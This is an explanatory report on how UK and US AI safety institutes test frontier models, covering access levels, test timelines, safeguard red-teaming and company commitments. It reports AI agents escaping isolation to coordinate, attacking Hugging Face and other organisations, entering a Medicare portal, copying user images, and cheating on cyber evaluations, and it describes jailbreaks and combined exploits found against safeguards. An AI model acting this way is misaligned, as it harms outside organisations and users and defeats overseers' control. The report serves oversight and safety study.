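| Queries with safeguards reduced or off | Ask dangerous questions without refusals or filters getting in the way | Roughly what the model can do, and how much the safeguards hold back |
| Partial view of the internals | See the probabilities behind each answer; retrain the model on their own data | A more precise estimate, and a more realistic upper limit |
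| Full view of the internals | Read and alter the model's calculations as it runs | Whether it has abilities or habits that no prompt has brought out |
| Company documents | Compare the developer's own tests and safeguard designs with their results | Whether the company's claims hold up, and where to look for gaps |

If a model refuses to explain how to culture a pathogen, a tester can't tell whether it lacks the knowledge or has only been trained to refuse. The difference matters because a jailbreak could later get the knowledge out of a model that has it. Testers therefore ask for a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse. They also need the version with safeguards, to see how well those safeguards work. Charnock and colleagues count access to either version as "black-box", since the tester only sends prompts and reads the responses.

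Partial or "grey-box" access helps testers assess rare behaviour. If a model gives a dangerous answer in 1% of attempts, a tester who asks a hundred times still has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of never seeing it. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. A tester who can read those probabilities can often estimate how likely a particular answer is without waiting for it to appear. Retraining the model on a small set of specialist examples may also bring out abilities that prompting missed.

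Full, or "white-box", access gives the most accurate results on openly available models. But as far as Charnock and colleagues could tell, outside evaluators had not tried it on a closed commercial model. Developers have reason to be cautious, because someone who can see that much of a model may be able to reconstruct parts of it. Testers can reduce the risk by working on the company's premises or through an interface that keeps the model on the company's servers.

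How much a tester can check independently depends partly on the company's documents, which range from extensive to almost useless. A developer may hand over its full test reports, with transcripts, or only confirm that its own tests did not contradict the outside tester's findings, as OpenAI once did for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

Charnock and colleagues combine all this into three access levels:

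| Level | Model | Information | Time | Suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, including a helpful-only version, versions saved during training, the model's written reasoning and the option to switch filters off | Basic, with more on safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates, or models posing little risk |
| AL2 | Also retraining, answer probabilities and the filters' responses | Also a detailed account of the company's test methods | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in capability |
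| AL3 | Also full access to the internals | Also full internal reports and details of the training data | More than 20 business days | Step changes, or releases that depend on the test |

Charnock and colleagues built the levels around the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. The code gives a British or American institute no right to demand anything, but the levels are still useful for comparing what institutes request. In October 2024 AISI said it needed a helpful-only model, the ability to switch safeguards off, a way to retrain the model, and regular talks with the developer's own testers. That list includes one AL2 item, retraining, but omits two AL1 items, the model's written reasoning and the versions saved during training. Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is "clearly within reach" for developers today.

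How much access the institutes get is harder to establish. NIST says that developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, so CAISI may sometimes test models with their safeguards intact. After AISI tested the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet in mid-2024, a forum post, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, argued that AISI's access must have been very shallow, because Anthropic would otherwise have mentioned deeper access. This was a guess, but outsiders had little other evidence.

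### How long they get

Twenty business days is four weeks, but testers often get about one. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators had a week with Claude Sonnet 4, and that AISI and Apollo Research, a private testing organisation, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

AISI's own plans show what a week can buy. In 2024 it was piloting three tiers of testing, with a worrying result in one tier leading to the next:

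- Tier 1 consists of automated tests, which take a few days to run and one to two weeks including checks and a report. They cover many subjects but give low confidence about the most a model can do.
- Tier 2 takes one to two weeks and adds work by hand, such as writing new attacks for that particular model and having experts probe it.
- Tier 3, for large jumps in capability or alarming results, takes several weeks. It may include trials with human volunteers.

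A week is therefore enough to run the automated tests and perhaps start the next tier. An institute that found something alarming on the fourth day would not have time to investigate it properly unless the developer chose to delay the release.

AISI tries to make up for this by preparing early. Its staff write the tests, decide how to score them and draft the report before the model arrives. They also considered doing most of the work on an earlier, similar model, though nobody had settled how similar it would have to be. Giving testers more time inconveniences the company. Developers also keep changing a model until launch, so testers who start four weeks ahead may end up describing a version the company never releases.

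### The tests

Most testing starts with sets of questions, and a second AI model marks the answers against rubrics written by human experts. This is quick, but it doesn't reproduce how someone trying to do harm would use the model, and UK AISI warns against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone.

To test a model's hacking ability, testers give it software tools and let it act as an agent, taking a series of steps towards a goal. One common test is a "capture the flag" challenge, in which the model must break into a practice computer system and find a hidden piece of text. Experts also question models directly, either working through a planned scenario or pursuing an open-ended goal such as making a lot of money.

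Human uplift studies come closest to measuring whether a model would help a novice do harm. One group attempts a task with the model's help, another uses ordinary tools such as internet search, and researchers compare the results. These studies are slow, and researchers must find harmless tasks that stand in for the dangerous ones.

A score on any of these tests can understate what a model can do. Better prompts, extra software or more computing time may raise the score, and a criminal might spend months on what testers do in days. A score can also overstate a model's hacking ability if the model reaches the flag through a loophole. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* lists a July 2026 report that AISI had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

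Testing also carries risks. AISI disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation. It then changed the security of its test systems.

### The joint tests of late 2024

The first results the two institutes published together concerned Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic released the model on 22 October 2024, and US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published their technical report on 19 November. Each institute ran its own "separate but complementary" tests, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024). Only US AISI published its biology results. *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, argued that the findings on biology and on safeguards both revealed "significant shortcomings".

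The second joint test covered OpenAI's o1, which the company released on 5 December 2024. The institutes gave OpenAI their findings before that date and published an overview on 18 December. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped with the American hacking tests, and others from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security with biology. The institutes compared o1 with four earlier models from OpenAI and Anthropic. These are the main scores in NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*:

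| Test | Run by | o1 | Best earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges | US | 45% | 35% |
| Apprentice-level hacking challenges | UK | 36% | 46% |
| Improving another AI model | US | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering | UK | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning | UK | 57% | 58% |

The two institutes got opposite results when they tested o1's hacking ability. The US institute found it ten points better than any earlier model, and the UK institute found it ten points worse. They used different tasks, and few of them. Ten points on the US test is four challenges, and three of the challenges that only o1 solved involved cryptography. The institutes concluded that o1 was broadly on a par with earlier models except in cryptography, which seems right.

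The o1 version the testers received also had trouble using software tools and formatting its answers. They wrote workarounds but warned that a version more suited to using tools might do better on many of the tests. They called their findings preliminary and said that more time and resources could have broadened them.

Both models are now far behind the frontier, but the tests remain useful as an example of two governments testing the same model and publishing different figures. A score from only one institute would have looked much more certain than it was.

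### Reporting back to the developer

The Financial Times reported in February 2024 that developers wanted AISI to clarify which tests it was running, how long they would take and what would happen if it found a risk. The government replied that it would share findings with developers as appropriate and expected them to deal with any risks before launch.

AISI answered the rest of the complaint in stages. That same month, UK AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* described the institute's test types and the risks they would look for. In October AISI said how long each tier would take and that it needed enough time to report back before release. It would not show companies its full methods, since a developer that knows the questions can train its model to pass. techUK (2024), the British technology trade association, told its members that AISI would keep the details confidential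 to prevent manipulation. AISI also wanted guarantees that companies would not log its prompts.

These answers left timing less settled than feedback. AISI can say how long a test takes, but the developer decides when to hand over the model and when to launch it. In October 2024, AISI also said it was still working out how to tell developers about findings related to national security.

Feedback was much better in 2025, when the institutes spent months working with OpenAI and Anthropic to try to break the companies' safeguards. In May, AISI began testing OpenAI's protections against biological misuse. It continued through the July launch of ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer, and the August launch of GPT-5. Staff from the two organisations met about once a week, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and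 AISI attacked it again.

OpenAI gave the testers helpful-only models, unreleased versions of its safeguards, its internal rules on biological misuse and the written reasoning of the AI models that monitor conversations. It also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. Depending on the report, OpenAI changed the product, corrected how it enforced its policies or retrained the filters. AISI also found settings that let harmful material pass unchecked, and OpenAI says it fixed those.

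CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, but it attacked the version that OpenAI had already released to customers. It found two new security flaws and at first thought that attackers couldn't use them. Its staff then combined the flaws with a way of misleading the AI. The combined attack worked about half the time, and in some circumstances it could have let a skilled attacker take control of a user's session. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

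Anthropic gave both institutes several versions of its "constitutional classifiers", filters designed to detect attempts to get dangerous help from its models. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the testers had models with every degree of protection, design documents, a list of known weaknesses and the filters' live scores. The two sides were in touch daily during critical phases. The testers found several universal jailbreaks, meaning methods that work across many different dangerous requests. Anthropic patched some weaknesses individually, but after one jailbreak it restructured its safeguards because a patch would have left them open to similar attacks.

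The deeper access helps explain why the testers found so many weaknesses. It also makes the weaknesses harder to interpret, since a real attacker would have no design documents and would risk a ban. OpenAI says that by the end, AISI thought the safeguards were substantially stronger and that anyone trying to develop a universal attack would probably set off enough warnings to lose their account. Neither company published attack success rates from before and after the fixes, so outsiders can't tell how much the safeguards improved.

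The public also can't read a detailed account from the institutes themselves. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* runs to a few paragraphs and refers readers to the companies' posts, and NIST did much the same. The companies' accounts are specific and include some embarrassing details, which makes them more believable, but they are still the public's main source on the government's inspection of those companies.

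### What the public gets to read

AISI withholds sensitive results, which makes sense when they contain a recipe or a working attack. But it also means outsiders can't tell whether unpublished results, such as the British biology findings on o1, were reassuring, alarming or inconclusive. In the US, CAISI later stopped publishing.

The most informative recent example is AISI's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 without a general release. AISI published its results on the model's hacking ability that month in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The model succeeded on 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025.

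AISI also tested Mythos Preview on a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attacker must complete 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office computing part, so the failure is weak evidence of how well it can attack industrial systems.

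The simulated network had no defenders watching it, and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone gave it access, and said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one. AISI also limited the computing used in each attempt, and the model was still improving when it reached the limit.

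In May, AISI tested a newer version of the model, which finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The rise from three to six on "The Last Ones" could be luck, because three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate between about 7% and 65%. The "Cooling Tower" result is stronger evidence of progress, because no model had completed that range before.

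Alongside its April findings, AISI advised organisations to install security updates, control who has access to their systems and keep proper logs. Following this advice requires no further cooperation from the developer, so a hospital or a small firm could have acted on it even if Anthropic had changed nothing.

### Why a finding cannot delay a release

Neither institute issues a licence, so a developer needs no approval from either before launching a model. NIST describes the 2026 agreements as "driving voluntary product improvements", and techUK told companies in 2024 to expect AISI's results to serve as early warnings rather than label a system safe or unsafe.

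This has a scientific reason as well as a legal one. In 2024 AISI thought the science of testing was too young for anyone to certify a model as safe. It had begun to work out capability thresholds, like those commenters proposed for NIST's guidelines, but had no agreed set. Without thresholds, there is no obvious score at which a launch should stop. A 73% success rate on expert hacking tasks is clearly worrying, but nobody can decide from that figure alone whether to cancel a release, limit it to certain customers or add more safeguards.

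Testing a model also leaves out much of what determines whether its release is safe. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including how it uses models internally, protects them from theft and makes safety decisions. An institute with a week's access to a model can check very little of this.

The institutes have some influence because they can warn ministers and other agencies, publish their findings, and give a company's own safety staff evidence for arguing about the launch date. Developers also have good reasons to fix a flaw that would embarrass them or hurt their customers, as OpenAI did in one day. But when a danger has no quick fix and the only adequate response is to wait while competitors launch, the institute can only advise, and the developer decides under its own safety framework.

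## Did the companies keep their promises?

The largest developers kept many of their promises to the two governments, most reliably their promises to publish something. Their promises to guard a model's weights or hold back a dangerous release are much harder to verify, because companies seldom agreed to publish evidence on these points and neither government appointed anyone to check.

### Scoring the White House commitments

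The eight White House commitments include no criteria for judging whether a company has kept them. In one, for instance, companies committed "generally" to protecting children and advancing privacy, which could mean many different things. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the commitments testable by splitting them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using phrases from the original text. They scored 16 companies on every indicator, using only what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024 and excluding leaks and press reports.

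Two of the researchers scored everything separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or about 76%. The whole team settled the rest by discussion. Two people answering yes or no at random would agree about half the time, so 76% is less impressive than it sounds. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments.

| Commitment | Example of an indicator | Indicators | Average score |
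|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Tests cover every risk on the White House's list | 3 | 35% |
| Sharing information | Gives governments information that isn't public | 4 | 53% |
| Securing model weights | Has a programme to detect insider threats | 3 | 17% or 23% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | Includes AI systems in its existing rewards programme | 2 | 34% |
| Marking AI-generated content | Watermarks images or records their origin | 4 | 92% |
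| Public reporting | Reports a model's limitations | 7 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | Empowers its trust and safety teams | 4 | 55% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | Helps citizens understand AI | 3 | 35% |

The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 indicators (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with four (13%), though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

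The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier developers, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Members earned points for belonging to the forum because they share information about risks through it. But membership could count toward at most two of the 30 indicators, or about 7 points of the roughly 33-point gap.

Anthropic's score for securing model weights is a good example of the method. There were three indicators:

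- Does the company keep its weights in a suitably secure environment? Yes. Anthropic had described several measures for protecting them, including controls that require two people.
- Does it have a programme to detect insider threats? Yes. Anthropic mentioned one in its safety framework.
- Does it limit access to the weights to staff who need it for their jobs? No. Anthropic had described tools for managing access, but had not specifically said that it restricted access to the weights.

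Anthropic therefore scored two out of three, or 67%. OpenAI and Microsoft got the same score, and no other frontier developer scored above 33%. Wang and colleagues give two averages for this commitment because Palantir, a data analysis company, gets zero in their text but full marks in their charts. The average is 17% with the zero and 23% with full marks. Both are lower than the average for any of the other seven commitments.

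A zero means the researchers found no public evidence good enough to award the point. It doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. The companies had promised to protect their model weights, but not to publish how, and a detailed description might help a thief. A company with excellent security but no public description of it would score the same as a company with no security.

Google, for example, got a zero for sharing information with governments. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned that point, for their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. Yet in November 2024, AISI had listed Google DeepMind among the companies that worked with it to test their most advanced systems. The difference is probably because the study relied on companies' own disclosures.

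A zero is more serious under the sixth commitment, because in it the companies promised to report publicly. Apple scored on only one of the seven indicators. OpenAI scored on five, and missed the points for reporting its flagship model's limitations and appropriate uses.

Some points were also generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for marking AI-generated content, many of them because they made no audio or image models. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 84%. Every company got a point for joining an information-sharing forum because all had joined the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, though the researchers weren't sure that its members shared information about risks there. Meta got its point for protecting children because it had partnerships with child-safety groups, although Wang and colleagues object that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of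 child sexual exploitation.

The scores also don't measure whether the commitments changed what companies did, since a company could earn points for things it was already doing. The commitments were narrower than they looked. The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful overall than GPT-4 and every other model then available. In September, the White House changed this to models more powerful than the company's own best model. On a strict reading, an original signatory that never trained a model more powerful than GPT-4 had promised very little.

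### What did anyone promise at Bletchley?

The dispute over Bletchley is about whether companies had promised to let AISI test their models before release.

Rishi Sunak announced at London Tech Week in June 2023 that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI would give UK researchers early access to new models for safety research, according to Morrison's *Rishi Sunak touts UK AI safety research at London Tech Week*. At Bletchley that November, a larger group of companies and governments discussed testing in a closing session, and the British chair published a statement of what they had agreed.

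The statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), contains no clause in which a company agrees to give a government access to a model. The participants "recognised the importance" of working together to test the next generation of models. They acknowledged that developers have a responsibility to carry out safety tests, and that models need testing before and after release. Governments recognised that they have a growing role in making sure that outsiders evaluate frontier models "developed within their countries".

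Most frontier developers are American, so the phrase about countries, read literally, gave Britain its clearest role over Google DeepMind, which is based in London. The statement also preserves the responsibilities of governments where companies deploy their models, so it doesn't rule out British testing of American models.

Sunak (2023) described the result in much firmer terms. In his closing speech, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, he announced a "landmark agreement" between governments and companies to work together on testing new models before release, and welcomed the companies' agreement to "deepen the privileged access that the UK has to their models". In a UK government press release from the same day, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, he called it a "historic agreement". Landi (2023), in *AI Safety Institute will make UK a 'global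 hub', Rishi Sunak says*, reported a deal to test models before release, while UKTN's *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak* (2023) noted that it was unclear whether the agreement was voluntary or binding.

In April 2024 Politico reported that Google DeepMind was the only leading developer to have given AISI access to a model before release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not, according to a summary in the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. Anthropic had released Claude 3 that March without letting AISI test it first.

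Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement", and that Anthropic was working with AISI on how governments might do it. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs and a former British deputy prime minister, objected to companies "jumping through hoops" in every jurisdiction. He said Meta's main relationship was with the US AI Safety Institute. Others in the industry worried that testing could leak trade secrets or delay releases.

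The Center for AI Safety concluded in its newsletter that governments should not trust companies to keep safety promises that conflict with their business interests. But when readers asked to see the promise that companies were said to have broken, nobody could produce a written version. One commenter argued that there had probably been a verbal agreement and that the companies had broken its spirit, but not any specific written commitment. The Center then revised the newsletter's opening paragraph to describe the evidence more clearly.

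Some people also disputed Politico's facts. One commenter on an online forum claimed to have heard privately, from people at AISI and at either OpenAI or Anthropic, that the article was very wrong and that Google DeepMind wasn't the only company sharing models early. The claim is second-hand, and the commenter didn't name any sources. It is also hard to reconcile with AISI's report that spring, which mentioned one frontier model tested before release, though a company could have shared a model that AISI hadn't finished testing.

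Later accounts can't even agree on who made the promise:

- Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* refers to four developers that agreed during the summit. Three of them had failed to deliver, so the four were presumably Google DeepMind and the three companies in Politico's story, including Meta.
- The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?*, from a British research body, also has four companies, but they are Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic. It dates their promise to before the summit.

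No published document shows which companies agreed, what they agreed to, or whether "access" meant access before release. In the replies Politico quoted, the companies discussed whether testing was practical, and none denied having made a promise. That is only weak evidence of an understanding, because contradicting the prime minister would have been awkward while they were negotiating with his institute. Most likely, executives agreed in general terms to cooperate, Sunak made the agreement sound firmer than it was, and the companies didn't correct him.

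### Who published a safety framework?

During the Seoul summit in May 2024, Computer Weekly asked the UK technology department whether voluntary promises were enough, given the trouble over access. The department replied that the agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves".

The Seoul commitments were easier to check because the safety frameworks were due before the Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025. The companies also agreed to be open about how they were carrying out the commitments, according to a summary by the law firm Freshfields.

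By September 2024, only four companies worldwide had published a framework, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). Several more followed just before the Paris summit. The number of signatories had grown from 16 to 20 by 7 February 2025, when the UK government updated its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

The testing nonprofit METR indexes the frameworks in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. A copy from March 2025, about a month after the deadline, lists seven signatories without a framework. A later copy lists six, because NVIDIA had since published its own.

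| What the company did | Companies |
|---|---|
| Published a framework by March 2025 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI |
| Published a draft by then and a final version in August 2025 | xAI |
| Published late | NVIDIA |
| Published something narrower | IBM (a summary of its existing AI governance), Samsung (a framework for AI on its devices) |
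| Published no framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

Counts of the companies that failed to publish therefore vary. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) gives eight, which matches the total if IBM and Samsung count as failures. The eight include all three Chinese signatories, 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu. Companies outside China also failed to publish, including Mistral in France, Inflection in the US and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi.

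All the American frontier developers that deal most closely with the two governments published safety frameworks, as the Seoul commitments required. Whether those frameworks fulfil the rest of the commitments depends on what they contain.

### How good are the frameworks?

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the twelve published frameworks without grading them. The frameworks share a basic pattern in which the company tests its models for severe risks and plans security measures, safeguards and ways to hold itself accountable.

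In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the companies' safety frameworks. The researchers work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses how AI companies manage risk. They based 65 criteria on how industries such as aviation and nuclear power handle danger, and scored each company from 0% to 100% on each one.

| Company | Overall score |
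|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% |
| OpenAI | 33% |
| G42 | 24% |
| Meta | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% |
| Amazon, Microsoft | 18% |
| NVIDIA, xAI | 16% |
| Magic | 11% |
| Naver | 10% |
| Cohere | 8% |

These low scores measure how far the companies are from the standards of much older industries, so Anthropic's 34% doesn't mean that it kept 34% of its Seoul promises. Existing practice at AI companies is a more modest standard. A company that copied the best of it on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18%.

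The ranking also depends on what the graders count. Stelling and colleagues graded only the frameworks' wording and put Meta just ahead of Google DeepMind. AI Lab Watch, a website that also considers companies' other safety work, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped G42, which they ranked third, write its framework.

In the Seoul commitments, companies agreed to define the point at which a risk would be intolerable. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Their limits often rely on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable criteria.

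They had also agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds. No company scored more than 50% for a clear policy on stopping. These are the four that reached 50%, and the weak points that Stelling and colleagues identified:

| Company | Policy on stopping in 2025 | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Halt development at "critical" levels of capability | Nothing about withdrawing a model already in use |
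| Anthropic | Pause training of more capable models; withdraw a model as a last resort | Softer wording for decisions about deployment |
| Meta | Stop development if its protections fail | Applies only if the model would "uniquely enable" a threat |
| xAI | "May temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" | Leaves the decision open, and applies only to "material and unjustifiable" risks |

Meta's condition is looser than it may appear, because its model doesn't uniquely enable an attack that another company's model already makes possible, however dangerous the attack is. OpenAI and Anthropic had similar clauses that let them take competitors' weaker safeguards into account when deciding what protections were adequate. If several companies used such clauses, each could cite the others to justify lowering its standards.

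Some evidence also suggests that companies have failed to follow their frameworks. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer usually reports its safety tests, although it had committed in its framework to sharing test results. In *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, Hersey (2025) reported that civil society groups were concerned that Google DeepMind was using a new way of releasing models to avoid its commitments on testing and transparency.

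### Changing the promise

Companies can also rewrite commitments they find inconvenient. xAI's draft framework set specific limits on dangerous capabilities. Grok 4 exceeded the limits on hacking, and the final framework xAI published a month later no longer contained the limits. Stelling and colleagues don't establish why xAI removed them. A company may have a good reason to change a limit, such as discovering that a test was badly designed, but unless it publishes an explanation, outsiders can't tell whether it has just lowered its standard.

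Anthropic made the most important change. Since 2023, it had pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training more capable models if its safeguards weren't adequate. It dropped that pledge in version 3 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

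Anthropic's main argument was that if it stopped while its competitors carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also relies more on published safety goals and regular risk reports.

This argument has some merit. If a competitor is about to release a similar model with weaker safeguards, a pause by Anthropic won't stop that capability from becoming available. The pause may also leave the company with less money and influence to use for safety work.

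But the pledge was most valuable in a close race like this one, when a company is most tempted to release a model before it's ready. A company with a comfortable lead loses relatively little by pausing. If every developer will pause only when it is well ahead, nobody will pause in a close race. Anthropic's rivals can also make the same argument about Anthropic.

The change is hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which contain no exception for companies with close competitors. But it doesn't necessarily put Anthropic in breach, because the commitments let each company set its own thresholds. The old pledge was also weaker than it sounded, since Anthropic could already lower its required safeguards if another developer had gone ahead without equivalent ones. SaferAI's grade of 34% is for the May 2025 version of the policy, not the new one.

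### What makes a promise checkable?

The promise to publish a framework was easy to check because it specified a document and a date, so outsiders can name the companies that broke it. But a company can keep such a promise with a thin document, as Cohere did with a framework that scored 8%.

Promises about conduct need to be equally definite. Naver scored only 10% overall, but it made one of the clearest commitments on testing frequency, promising to test its models every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold. An outsider with access to Naver's records could check whether it had done so, but nobody could check a promise to test models "as appropriate".

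Fitting the promise to the company also helps. The White House asked all 16 signatories to protect model weights, although some weren't primarily model developers. It did better in 2024, when separate commitments on image-based sexual abuse gave Meta and Microsoft different duties because they run different kinds of platform.

Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, explaining how they acted on each part. They praise Anthropic for keeping a web page that lists its commitments alongside its actions, though they don't endorse every claim on it. Companies can judge their own compliance too generously. Meta claimed to have fulfilled its promise to share information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers gave credit only for sharing something beyond what was already public. Salesforce cited a programme that rewards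 people for finding security flaws, but didn't specify that it covered the company's AI systems.

An outside auditor could settle many of these questions if the company gave it access and let it publish. None of the twelve companies promised in its framework to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. The accord that six technology companies signed with President Trump in September 2026 provides for outside auditors but is not legally binding.

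California can now fine large developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to make fewer of them or word them so loosely that nobody can prove a violation.

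## What do companies tell governments when something goes wrong?

In 2026, companies mostly decided for themselves what to tell governments, and sometimes told them months after the event. AI agents built by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta accessed external computer systems without permission while the companies or their contractors were testing or training them. At the time, California's SB 53 was the only American law in force that required frontier developers to report safety incidents, and state officials decided that the best-known case did not qualify under it.

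### Three incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had reduced their usual refusals to do so. The AI agents in the test were supposed to work separately in an isolated environment. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) reports METR's findings that more than 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 later joined an attack on Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

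The agents reached the public internet on 9 July, according to California's later complaint against OpenAI, summarised in YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026). OpenAI dates the attack itself to 11–13 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and announced it on 16 July, before OpenAI had connected it to its own tests. California says OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face as a concerned customer. On 20 July OpenAI worked out that its agents were probably responsible, and it said so publicly the next day.

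OpenAI therefore seems to have learned of the attack from the victim, though it had seen earlier signs of trouble. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the company acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, and California alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored warnings for six weeks. METR did not establish what OpenAI knew or when.

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review its own hacking tests, according to an article on the legal commentary site Mondaq (2026). Anthropic found that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations. It said a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic disclosed the break-ins on 30 July, and the tests went back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

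The third case took the longest to be reported to a government. In June, an OpenAI agent entered a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Insider's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI атаковали сайт Минобразования США*, citing the Associated Press, reports that OpenAI told the Australian authorities on 10 September. OpenAI says it found no sign that the agent had read patient records. This could be consistent with California's complaint, which alleges that OpenAI's models took non-public data from Australian government websites in June, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports.

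| | Hugging Face | Anthropic's three organisations | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 11–13 July | In tests going back to April | June |
| Company's discovery | 20 July, after earlier warning signs | Late July, in a review of past tests | No date in The Insider's account |
| Notice to the victim or government | Hugging Face found the attack itself; OpenAI named its agents by 21 July | No date in Mondaq's account | 10 September |
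| Public disclosure | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI | 30 July | By 26 September, by Australia's prime minister |

At least ten weeks passed between the Medicare incident and OpenAI's notification. OpenAI may have been slow to detect the incident, or it may have detected it and been slow to tell anyone. A reporting deadline would help only with the second problem.

Reuters linked OpenAI to another incident, in which agents hijacked a German website in May. OpenAI had not disclosed it. On 25 September OpenAI said its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with several US government websites, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites* (2026). The agents had collected public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI, separately found that agents apparently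 linked to OpenAI had tried and failed to attack an Education Department website.

By then OpenAI had notified dozens of organisations. Gândul's *Agenții AI ai OpenAI au scăpat de sub control*, relaying the BBC's reporting, says the company gives each organisation the facts and lets it decide whether and when to go public. OpenAI also found at least 53 cases in which an agent took an image from a ChatGPT user's activity and transferred it elsewhere.

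### Which of these notices did the law require?

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), frontier developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
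- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. A model might cause such harm by helping to make a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

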